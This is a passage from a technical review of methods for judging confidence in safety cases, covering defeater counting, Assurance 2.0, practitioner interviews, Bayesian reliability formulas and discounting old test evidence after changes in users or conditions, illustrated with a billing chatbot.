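The list behind the score shows the assessor where confidence has been lost and what would restore it. In this case, the company needs to repeat the tests with the new index and check the graders on the rival's contracts. Six settled doubts need no new work, so the company avoids a complete reassessment. If it had only a single figure, such as 85% confidence, it might know that the takeover should lower the figure but not what to do next. Goodenough and colleagues attach more importance to the remaining doubts than to the total.

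The method also lets an assessor list a doubt without inventing a probability for it. To express the effect of the takeover as a probability, the assessor would have to estimate how likely the new customers are to differ enough to matter, perhaps before anyone has graded any of their conversations.

To know which doubts to reopen, the company has to record why it settled each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for every defeater that gives the reasons for including or dismissing it, its severity and the assumptions behind the assessment. Suppose the company dismissed the doubt about unrepresentative customers by comparing the test conversations with billing profile 3. If the card states that the dismissal depends on that profile, a takeover that changes the profile is an obvious reason to reopen the doubt.

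BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, used Bayesian networks to help prepare six safety cases between 2010 and 2016, then used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. In assessing its own work, the company acknowledges that eliminative induction is not quantitative but believes that it makes the safety case "more honest".

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) concede in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that assessors will never identify every defeater, partly because a system's environment may change and people may use it in ways nobody imagined.

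### Graydon's objections

Graydon mainly objects that the count uses the name of Cohen's grade without meeting the conditions that made the grade valid. Cohen's tests have an order, and each includes all the earlier ones, so among hypotheses of the same kind, a higher grade always means more support. The grade is a rank, so it shows which hypothesis has more support but not how much more, and adding grades together makes no sense.

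Drift can lower a grade under Cohen's rules much further than it lowers the simple count. Suppose the assessor ranked the doubt about unrepresentative customers first. Under Cohen's rules, the takeover would reduce the grade to 0|12 until the company had tested the new customers, no matter how many lesser doubts were still settled. The simple count falls only to 6|12.

The count also gives every doubt the same weight. Graydon imagines doubting a software test report because the testers may have tested the wrong version, or because random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was writing it. The second doubt is almost absurd, yet eliminating it adds as much to the score as eliminating the first. Goodenough's team accept that doubts differ in importance. They reply, in a passage Graydon quotes, that developers would leave out trivial doubts just as they leave trivial hazards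 out of a safety case.

This reply relies on people who may want a high score not to pad the list of doubts. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and the company could turn 9|12 into 19|22 by listing ten trivial doubts and dismissing them all. Graydon adds that even honest analysts may produce lists of different lengths. The doubts on a typical list might be similar enough in weight for the count to work reasonably well, but Graydon found no study that had checked this.

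The other main objection is that the score depends on how an analyst divides the doubts. In an example by Goodenough's team, the same evidence about a computer program scores either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code. The team replies that one doubt remains in both cases, so readers should look at the remaining doubts. Doing so also counters padding, since the company with a score of 19|22 still has three open doubts.

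However, an analyst can also divide the open doubts differently. The three in the last column of the table could become one, "the tests may not show how the assistant will behave". The score would then rise from 8|10 to 9|10, although the company has done no further work. Counting only the open doubts therefore has the same weakness as the full score, and the assessor has to read the doubts themselves.

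Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to calculate with these scores, using the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. A score of 8|10 gives a mean of 0.8, and 9|12 gives a mean of 0.75. The higher mean doesn't settle which case is better, because the calculation treats the paper-bill fee and the unreliable graders as equal pieces of evidence.

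These objections are no reason to avoid keeping a list of doubts. Graydon considers an older method by Hawkins and colleagues consistent with Bacon's idea. It records doubts and the reasons for accepting those that remain, but gives no score. Graydon recommends giving the count of eliminated doubts a different name and warning clearly that nobody has established its validity, but thinks an imperfect measure might still be useful if research showed that its benefits outweighed the harm from misleading scores.

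### Defeaters and residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and judging safety cases, uses defeaters without counting them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A single open doubt about any part of the argument makes the top claim unsupported, however many other doubts the developers have refuted. A case at 11|12 therefore gets the same verdict as one at 6|12.

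If the developers investigate a doubt and refute it, the claim regains its support. They can keep the refuted doubt on file so a later assessor can find it after a change. If they confirm the doubt, they have to revise the argument and perhaps the system. Until they do, the claim counts as unsupported rather than false, unless the doubt states the claim's exact negation.

Developers can also accept a doubt as residual, which means leaving it open and explaining in writing why the risk is tolerable, given how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do. For the case as a whole, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires developers to have considered every credible doubt and to be confident that none of those remaining would change the decision.

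This standard separates the two versions of 9|12. The company could probably accept the doubt about paper-bill fees if its test results leave room for another 0.1 percentage points. It could not accept the doubt about the graders, because they may have missed enough failures to make the claim false. The company also had to justify leaving two doubts open in the original 8|10, one about the supplier and one about tricks that customers might share.

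Some doubts matter more than others, so Assurance 2.0 requires a judgement about each one. The judgement may be wrong, but a reviewer can challenge a written reason more easily than a count of eliminated doubts. Because the logical test gives only a pass or fail, Bloomfield and Rushby add a separate numerical measure for arguments that pass.

The framework also helps decide when old evidence no longer settles a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the two are about equal, the evidence doesn't support the claim. In their example, engineers validated a test oracle extensively against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The validation would look the same whether or not the oracle can judge the changed requirements. They conclude that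 the evidence has no value without further information about the oracle and the changes.

That verdict is right for the changed requirements but too harsh for the rest. An old audit of the company's graders is still good evidence of how well they understand the original contracts, though not the rival's. The company can keep using that evidence by making separate claims about the two groups of customers.

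Bloomfield and colleagues regard open defeaters as temporary doubts that arise while people develop or review a case, but deployment keeps producing new ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, therefore recommends a procedure for investigating new doubts quickly after release, starting with the most significant. To follow it, assessors have to rank doubts by importance, as Cohen did, instead of simply counting them.

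### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. They recruited through their own professional networks, sending 29 invitations. Participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, most often in the car, defence, aviation and rail industries. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently and agreed on 57% of the detailed labels, which rose to 97% after they discussed their disagreements.

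All 19 participants had relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. The interviewer asked open questions, so some participants may have used methods they didn't mention. The study doesn't report how many of the 12 turned their defeaters into a score, so its results support looking for doubts more than counting them.

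One participant's organisation had prepared a safety case for every release of its product. When it first tried eliminative induction, it found about 25 problems that it had missed in several earlier safety cases, and about 12 of these problems were difficult to fix. This is one person's recollection, and another thorough review might have found some of the same problems.

Participants also reported having no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts. They disagreed about whether to leave resolved doubts in the finished case, where readers unfamiliar with the method might take them for weaknesses. Some had encountered Graydon's objection about dividing doubts in practice, pointing out that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which may make confidence look higher than it should.

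The sample was small, and Diemert and colleagues do not claim that it represents the profession, given how they recruited it. Only six participants had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the case.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. The critics distrusted the results and found the input numbers hard to justify. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". But 11 of the 13 knew of such methods without having used them on a real system, and another had not heard of them before the interview. Two participants had used such a method, of whom one was positive and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the methods' poor reputation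 than of how well they work.

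## Scoring confidence with probabilities

Bayesian confidence is a probability, so it can give different weights to the doubt about a paper-bill fee and the doubt about unreliable graders, which a Baconian score counts equally. But the assessor has to state a belief about the assistant before seeing the test results and assume a model of how the tests behave. Drift can undermine the starting belief and the assumed model as well as the results.

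### From a clean test to a probability

Let X be the assistant's unknown rate of serious failure. The simplest starting belief is a uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the rate is x and the conversations are independent, the probability of n conversations without a serious failure is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. Bayes' rule weights each possible rate by this probability, so low rates gain weight and high rates lose it. Confidence in the claim is the share of the total weight that lies below 2.5%:

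$$P(X \le 0.025 \mid n \text{ clean}) = \frac{\int_0^{0.025}(1-x)^n\,dx}{\int_0^1(1-x)^n\,dx} = 1-0.975^{\,n+1}$$

After 118 clean conversations, one fewer than the classical calculation needed, this gives 95.1%. Unlike the classical 95%, this figure is a degree of belief that this particular assistant meets the limit.

The method also works when the test includes failures. After k serious failures in n conversations, the uniform prior becomes a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and confidence is again the share of that distribution below 2.5%. Confidence is about 98% for 36 failures in 2,000 conversations but about 85% for 12 in 667, although the estimated failure rate is 1.8% in both tests.

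### What the result depends on

An assessor who uses a uniform prior, which may sound neutral, expects the assistant to fail in half of all conversations and starts with only 2.5% confidence in the claim. An assessor with good experience of similar assistants might start as if they had already seen 38 clean conversations, and would then need only 80 real clean ones to reach 95%. If that experience came from an earlier model, however, a supplier's update removes the reason for counting those 38 conversations.

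Some priors make a clean test much less convincing. Suppose the assessor thinks the failure rate is either 2% or 2.6%, with equal probability. After 119 clean conversations, confidence in the claim is only about two-thirds, because that many clean conversations do little to distinguish such similar rates.

**Independence.** Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If x is the overall failure rate and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure, the probability of n clean results is

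$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. An assistant that fails in 5% of conversations, twice the permitted rate, has a 0.2% chance of completing 119 conversations without failing if its failures are independent. If 80% of its failures are followed by another in the next conversation, the chance is 27%.

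Even a slight suspicion of dependence can matter. Suppose the assessor uses the uniform prior but allows a 1% chance that the test is badly designed. In the bad test, every conversation is a variation on one dispute, which the assistant either always handles or always gets wrong, and the assistant's true failure rate is 5%. After 119 clean conversations, confidence in the 2.5% claim is 44% instead of 95%. After 1,000, it falls to 9%, because the bad test would usually produce a long clean run. The fall is steep partly because long clean runs are very unlikely under the uniform prior, and a more favourable prior would soften it. But the direction agrees with *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which found that confidence calculated by assuming independence becomes increasingly optimistic after many tests.

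The automated grader in the earlier example missed a third of the serious failures that experts found. If such a grader had scored the 119 clean conversations, confidence would be 87%, and reaching 95% would take 178 clean conversations. This correction works only if the company knows what share of failures the grader misses. Extra conversations will not reveal a type of failure that the grader cannot detect.

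The records also need enough detail to distinguish kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. It shows that a log that omits the kind of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic confidence, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The assistant's log should therefore distinguish bad advice from a disclosure of private data. The paper's method still assumes that each label is correct.

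These formulas don't include the date when evidence was collected, so a conversation from last spring counts as much as one from yesterday unless the assessor gives older evidence less weight.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao credit to Bishop and colleagues, needs only one or a few facts about prior belief and gives the lowest confidence consistent with them. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, partly because its developers had to follow a strict industrial standard.

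Suppose the assessor's one fact is a prior probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The claim is that the rate is at most p, which is larger than ε. Many priors fit this fact, because θ could lie anywhere from 0 to ε and the remaining 1 − θ anywhere above ε. After n clean results, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each rate x by (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>, which gets smaller as x rises. The prior that gives the lowest confidence therefore has two features:

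- All of θ sits at ε, because a clean run favours every lower rate more strongly.
- All of 1 − θ sits just above p, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be for a false claim. Any probability left between ε and p would count in the claim's favour.

Adding the two weights and taking the share that supports the claim gives

$$C_{\min} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

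Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and θ = 0.8 for a self-driving car, where the unit is one driving scenario. Their own method combines evidence from two seasons. With a single set of conditions and 1,000 clean scenarios, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9048}{0.8\times0.9048+0.2\times0.3677}\approx0.91$$

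Confidence has risen from at least 80% to at least 91%, and it takes 1,731 clean scenarios to reach 95%.

The result is conservative only relative to the prior belief that the assessor supplied. A uniform prior gives 63% confidence after the same 1,000 scenarios, because it initially assigns almost no probability to such a low failure rate. If θ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the guaranteed confidence falls from 91% to 71%. An assessor who bases θ on how a system was developed therefore has to reconsider it when the developers change their process, even if every test result is still valid.

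The method also works poorly for claims that allow some failures, like the one about the assistant. Suppose the assessor's only fact is 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2%. One serious failure then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the fact allows a prior that puts all of the 80% on a rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out.

To avoid this, the assessor has to add a lower limit. After 36 failures in 2,000 conversations, the guaranteed confidence in the 2.5% claim is only 17% if the 80% covers rates between 1% and 2%, but 95% if it covers rates between 1.5% and 2%. Few assessors could justify choosing one range over the other before the test. In the assistant's case, it would be more honest to use several ordinary priors and report how much the answers differ.

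Researchers have extended the method in other ways. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars and derives a worst-case prior with three points instead of two. Salako and Zhao let the assessor specify a degree of doubt about independence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will run without failure for a future period, a figure that may be more useful to a company deciding whether to keep a system running.

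### Passing confidence up an argument

A failure count supports one claim, but a safety argument also depends on claims that counting can't test. The assistant's argument rests on seven assumptions, including that the graders are accurate and that somebody reads the escalations promptly. If the top claim is true whenever all its components are true, there are two simple ways to combine confidence in them.

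The product rule multiplies the confidence in each component. If the components are independent, the product is exactly the probability that all of them are true. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each component, defined as one minus the confidence in it, and subtracts the total from one. This gives a lower limit on the probability that all the components are true, because the probability that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, lists independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum-of-doubts limit holds without it.

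Barrett and colleagues applied the rules to part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims supported this: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, the developer would revise its safety case within another five days, and it would take the model offline within one more day. Four further conditions had to hold for the reasoning to be sound, so the argument had seven components in all.

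With illustrative confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three supporting claims, and some doubt about the conditions, the product rule gave about 20%. The sum of doubts exceeded one, so that rule guaranteed no confidence at all. Barrett and colleagues then calculated what an overall confidence of 95% would require. If all seven components were equally certain, each would need about 99.3% under either rule:

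$$0.9927^7\approx0.95,\qquad 1-7\times0.00714\approx0.95$$

An assessor who was justifiably 99.3% confident in such judgements would be wrong about once in every 140. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about future attacks. These seven components were also only a small part of a larger case.

The assistant's seven assumptions would need the same 99.3% each, before allowing for any statistical uncertainty in the tests. Now suppose the company replaces its expert reviewers and has not yet checked the new ones, so confidence in the graders falls to 90%. Overall confidence falls to about 86% under either rule:

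$$0.9927^6\times0.90\approx0.86$$

Neither rule lets the other six components make up for the loss. Under both, a more detailed assessment also tends to score lower. If an assessor replaced one component at 99.3% with ten more detailed ones at 99.3% each, confidence in that part of the argument would fall to 93%, even though the closer examination might have made it more trustworthy. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to compensate by raising the result by hand, an adjustment that Barrett and colleagues describe as subjective.

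In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. They choose a rule based on why the claim has several parts. The table shows the overall confidence their rules give for three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the parts support the claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary; dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
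| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences, here 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk, here 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| All address the same doubts | Highest value | 90% |
| Each is an independent way of removing the same doubts | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

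The cyberattack example is a chain, since the developer can't respond to an attack that it hasn't detected. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the supporting claims already have this conditional form, so multiplying their probabilities is exact for that example.

The choice of rule can matter more than the numbers that go into it. An assessor who wants a high score could describe three necessary parts as three independent safeguards and raise it from 61% to 99.7%. A reviewer should therefore check why the rule was chosen before checking the confidence in each part.

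### When one change weakens several claims

The components of an argument often share assumptions. In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues observe that the same budget, staff and research may support monitoring, revision of the safety case and removal of the model. A budget cut could therefore slow all three at once.

For the assistant, suppose three of the seven components depend on the company's policy database being current. After a hurried update, the assessor sees a 10% chance that the database is wrong, in which case all three components fail. Confidence in each of the three falls to about 89%. Multiplying the seven new values gives 69%, but this counts the same 10% doubt three times. The assessor can avoid that by making the database a separate component and judging the other seven on the assumption that it is correct. Overall confidence is then 95% × 90%, or about 86%.

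So when every component is necessary, treating shared doubts as independent makes the result too low, provided the assessor has lowered the confidence in every affected component. The 86% is still fragile, because confirming that the database is wrong would make three components fail at once and leave the argument with no support. Three separate doubts of 10% would rarely all come true.

Shared assumptions are more dangerous when two kinds of evidence are supposed to back each other up. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis provides 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If both miss the same unreachable code, the analysis may add no confidence, leaving the doubt at 5%, ten times as high.

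The assistant could lose the benefit of a second check in this way. Suppose experts grade its conversations and an automated grader checks them again. If both consult the same outdated refund policy, both will approve the same wrong advice. They may have provided two nearly independent checks before the policy changed, but afterwards they provide only one. Neither grader has become less careful, and their agreement might even look reassuring.

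A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts influence which others, with probabilities attached. Bloomfield and Rushby use one for a software test in which an error in the specification can affect both the program and the oracle that checks it. They warn that no program can derive these links from the safety argument, because the argument doesn't contain them. Somebody who understands the system has to draw them, and update the diagram when a change creates a new link.

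### Objections to quantified confidence

A single probability can hide the difference between a false claim and an unsupported one. Confidence of 50% might mean that good evidence points both ways, or that the supplier has just replaced the model and there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by assigning separate amounts to belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, with 0.2 assigned to the belief that it is on, 0.5 to the belief that it is off, and 0.3 left uncommitted. Subjective logic makes a similar division. Combining several such opinions is difficult, and researchers have proposed many competing rules for doing so.

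*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is the most thorough criticism of numerical confidence. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They repeated the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. For nine of the techniques, they found a case that gave implausible results. The other three had no suitable example, so they could not be tested this way.

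Some techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about a single hazard strongly unfavourable. Belief in the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, belief fell to 0.08.

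With another technique, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. If a new kind of customer made the assistant's original list of disputes obsolete, a technique like this could leave the score almost unchanged.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would never reach these calculations, because its logical check would first reject an argument with strong evidence against one hazard or almost no confidence in its list of hazards. Their rules also multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the total is 89.9% with a trusted list and 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%.

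This answers the extreme examples well, but not moderate ones. A component that falls from 99% to 80% might still pass the logical check, and the average over 20 components would fall by only about one percentage point. Averages can also depend on how the assessor divides the argument. Two parts with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the assessor splits the stronger part into ten and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller part would have less evidence and so less confidence. A simpler remedy is to weight each part by its share of the risk. If the ten new parts together keep the original part's half share, the average stays at 72.5%.

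Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source for the inputs, a problem that better arithmetic can't fix. There are records of how often a type of valve fails, but not of how often a claim turns out to be true when an assessor is 90% confident in it. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements more repeatable by having language models play a panel of experts. But Graydon and Holloway note that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that the judgements are accurate.

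The evidence that the techniques work was also thin. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, with 31 master's students, in which the researchers apparently used the same answers to set up the technique and to assess it. They also found a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Their opinions can't establish that it would. A convincing test would compare confidence scores with later accidents, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

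Finally, many of the techniques produced a score with no guidance on how to use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using confidence to weight two estimates of risk, one if the argument is right and one if it is wrong. Suppose the assistant fails in 2.5% of disputes if its argument is right and 10% if it is wrong. The company should then expect a failure rate of about 2.9% at 95% confidence and about 3.5% at 86%. The calculation shows how much a loss of confidence raises the expected failure rate, but the 10% is another judgement that somebody has to defend.

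### Using the numbers to rank doubts

Expressing confidence in words can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They also recall the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. The estimates were more precise than "fair chance", but they gave the managers a reason to discount what the engineers knew.

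A more modest use of numbers avoids part of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for finding parts of an argument that need investigation, because a weak component strongly affects the result of either rule. They had earlier suggested entering deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for strong claims and 5% for weak ones, to learn where changes have the most effect. Guiochet and colleagues vary one component at a time between its lowest and highest plausible values and compare the effects on the top claim.

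Suppose the assessor does this for the assistant, starting with all seven components at 99.3%. Confidence in the graders could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99.9%, which would put the total between 81% and 96%. Confidence that every component belongs to release 12 could be anywhere from 98% to 99.9%, which would put the total between 94% and 96%. The graders could change the total more, so the company should check them first. The company doesn't need to believe that the true total is 95% to conclude this, and the conclusion would hold even if all the other components were somewhat weaker than the assessor thought.

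The ranking still depends on judgement, since an assessor who trusts the graders too much will give them too narrow a range. But the claim that the graders are the larger worry is easier to defend than a figure of 99.3%. It is also easier to test, because the company can have several assessors independently rank the doubts about the same argument and see whether they put the same ones at the top.

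## Reducing the weight of evidence when conditions or users change

If the users or operating conditions have changed since a test, the assessor has to decide how much the results should still count, and expresses this as an evidence weight from 0 to 1. Multiplying the number of observations by the weight gives the effective sample size, which is the number of fully relevant observations that would provide the same amount of evidence. For example, 300 old conversations at a weight of 0.5 count as 150.

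Suppose the assistant has completed 300 test conversations with residential customers without a serious failure, and the company now wants to offer it to small businesses. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor who counts all 300 conversations has 99.95% confidence that the assistant will fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of the businesses' conversations, while one who discards them has 2.5% confidence in the same claim. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al.) reports that engineers often choose between these two extremes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends working out which evidence still applies instead of assuming that all of it does or repeating every test.

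There are several choices between the extremes, and each rests on a different belief about the change.

| Choice | What the assessor has to believe | A change it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The change has no effect on failures | A new colour scheme for the chat window |
| Discard everything | The old results reveal nothing about the new setting | A first launch in another language |
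| Reweight by the new mix of requests | Each kind of request fails as often as before | A price rise that brings more contract disputes |
| Give it a fixed weight | The old failure rate is probably close to the new one | An extension to similar customers |
| Let it fade with time | Small, unseen changes keep accumulating | Months of ordinary use |
| Constrain belief | The new setting is probably no worse | An extension to customers with simpler accounts |

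### Reweighting by the new mix of requests

Now suppose that the assistant handles every billing conversation and not only disputes. It fails seriously in 0.1% of ordinary queries and 6% of hard disputes. If h is the share of hard disputes, the overall failure rate is

$$p = 0.001\,(1-h) + 0.06\,h$$

With 95% ordinary queries and 5% hard disputes, the rate is 0.40%. With a 55/45 mix, it is 2.76%. The rate crosses the 2.5% limit when hard disputes reach about 41% of the total, even if the model doesn't change. Recalculating it requires only the new mix and no new tests. If hard disputes become rarer, the old results support the claim more strongly.

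But the old tests may contain very little evidence about the requests that now matter most. Suppose the company tested 2,000 conversations in the original mix and found two serious failures in 1,900 ordinary queries and six in 100 hard disputes. Hard disputes then rise to 30% of conversations. The reweighted estimate is 1.87%, which is under the limit, but each tested hard dispute now counts six times as much as before. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 360 conversations drawn from the new mix. With only 100 hard disputes tested, their true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5%, which would put the overall rate at about 3.5%. The claim therefore loses its support long before hard disputes reach 41%.

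By the same calculation, the company should test more hard disputes next, because more ordinary queries would hardly help. If it tests another 900 hard disputes and they fail at the same 6%, the highest plausible failure rate for hard disputes falls to 7.4% and the overall figure to about 2.3%. Zhao recommends checking for extreme weights and a small effective sample size whenever an assessor reweights old tests.

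Zhao's example of GPT-4o's uneven reading-comprehension scores comes from research on HIP-LLM, a method for estimating a language model's reliability for a stated mix of tasks. Its creators, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, varied the share of questions from the harder of the two tests. Where GPT-4o had scored 90.9% and 55.2%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 90% and 84%. Simple averages of those scores show how differently the two models respond:

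| Share of the harder test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

A rough estimate of its mix would be enough for a company using Sonnet 4.5 for these tasks, but not for one using GPT-4o. However, the mixes were simulated, and the 55.2% may be wrong, because another passage in the same paper ranks GPT-4o above two models that scored 82% and 86% on that test. The lesson about uneven models doesn't depend on that score, but the score is too doubtful to use for predicting how GPT-4o would perform in deployment.

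Reweighting also needs records that sort conversations into the right kinds. Salako and Muhammad describe logs for self-driving cars that tag every decision with the software version and the conditions. An assessor can then pick out, for example, daytime driving on dry city streets at 10 to 15 metres per second. The assistant's failures can't be reweighted if its log records only their total. If the new mix is uncertain, Zhao suggests using a range. If hard disputes could make up anywhere from 20% to 35% of conversations, the estimate in the example runs from 1.3% to 2.2%.

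The riskiest assumption is that each kind of request still fails as often as it did. "Hard dispute" might have meant a disagreement over one late fee during the company's tests, and might mean a contested contract with three amendments once businesses join. The 6% failure rate would then no longer apply, even though the label is the same. The company can check by grading a modest sample of each kind of request from the new customers. If the rates differ, it needs either finer categories or a lower weight for the old results.

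### Giving old evidence a fixed weight

Statisticians who run clinical trials often want to count patients from an earlier trial, but not fully. One of their standard tools is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$\text{belief}(x) \;\propto\; L(x \mid \text{old data})^{a} \times \text{initial prior}(x)$$

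For n clean conversations, this turns (1 − x)<sup>n</sup> into (1 − x)<sup>an</sup>, exactly as if the test had contained a × n conversations. With a uniform initial prior, confidence in the 2.5% claim is therefore

$$1-0.975^{\,an+1}$$

For the 300 clean conversations with residential customers, the weight has these effects:

| Weight | Effective sample size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 99.95% |
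| 0.5 | 150 | 97.8% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 78.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% |

At a weight of 0.2, the 300 old conversations count as 60, so the company needs 58 new failure-free conversations with businesses to restore 95% confidence. Without the old evidence, it would need 118.

The shorter test makes it easier for a bad system to pass. An assistant that fails in exactly 2.5% of business conversations would get through 118 of them without failing about 5% of the time, but through 58 about 23% of the time. One that fails in 5%, twice the permitted rate, would pass the longer test only 0.2% of the time and the shorter one 5% of the time. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for borrowing old data, warns that if the old and new data conflict, borrowing biases the result and produces more false positives, which here means approving an assistant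 that should have failed.

A fixed weight also leaves the estimated failure rate almost unchanged. At a weight of 0.5, 36 failures in 2,000 conversations count as 18 in 1,000, which is still 1.8%. Confidence in the claim falls from 98% to about 91%, or to about 80% at a weight of 0.25. If a price rise has doubled the share of contract disputes, the assessor knows which way the failure rate has moved, but a fixed weight doesn't use that knowledge. It is better suited to a change such as the extension to businesses, where the rate might move either way.

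### Justifying the weight

Nothing in the power prior itself determines whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.5, and in the example that choice decides whether the claim passes. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it. The best weight is the one that gives the most accurate predictions of the new data, where a forecast loses more points the less probability it gave to what happened. For a single failure rate, the formula is

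$$a^{*}=\frac{1}{1+2ND}$$

N is the number of old observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new settings, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if the failure rates are the same. As N grows, the effective sample size aN approaches a ceiling of 1/(2D), so beyond a certain point, more old data add almost nothing.

If the assistant's failure rate was 1.8% in the old setting, the formula gives approximately these values for 2,000 old conversations:

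| Failure rate in the new setting | Best weight | Effective sample size | Ceiling, however many old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1 | 2,000 | None |
| 2.1% | 0.52 | 1,040 | 2,170 |
| 2.5% | 0.18 | 370 | 450 |
| 3.4% | 0.05 | 100 | 107 |

Reznik compared the formula with exact calculations for rates between 20% and 50% and found the weights within about 11% of each other. For failures as rare as the assistant's, the table is only a rough guide. Reznik also shows that counting all the old data at a reduced weight is better than keeping a random subset of the same effective size. For example, 60 conversations drawn at random from the 300 would give a noisier estimate than all 300 at a weight of 0.2.

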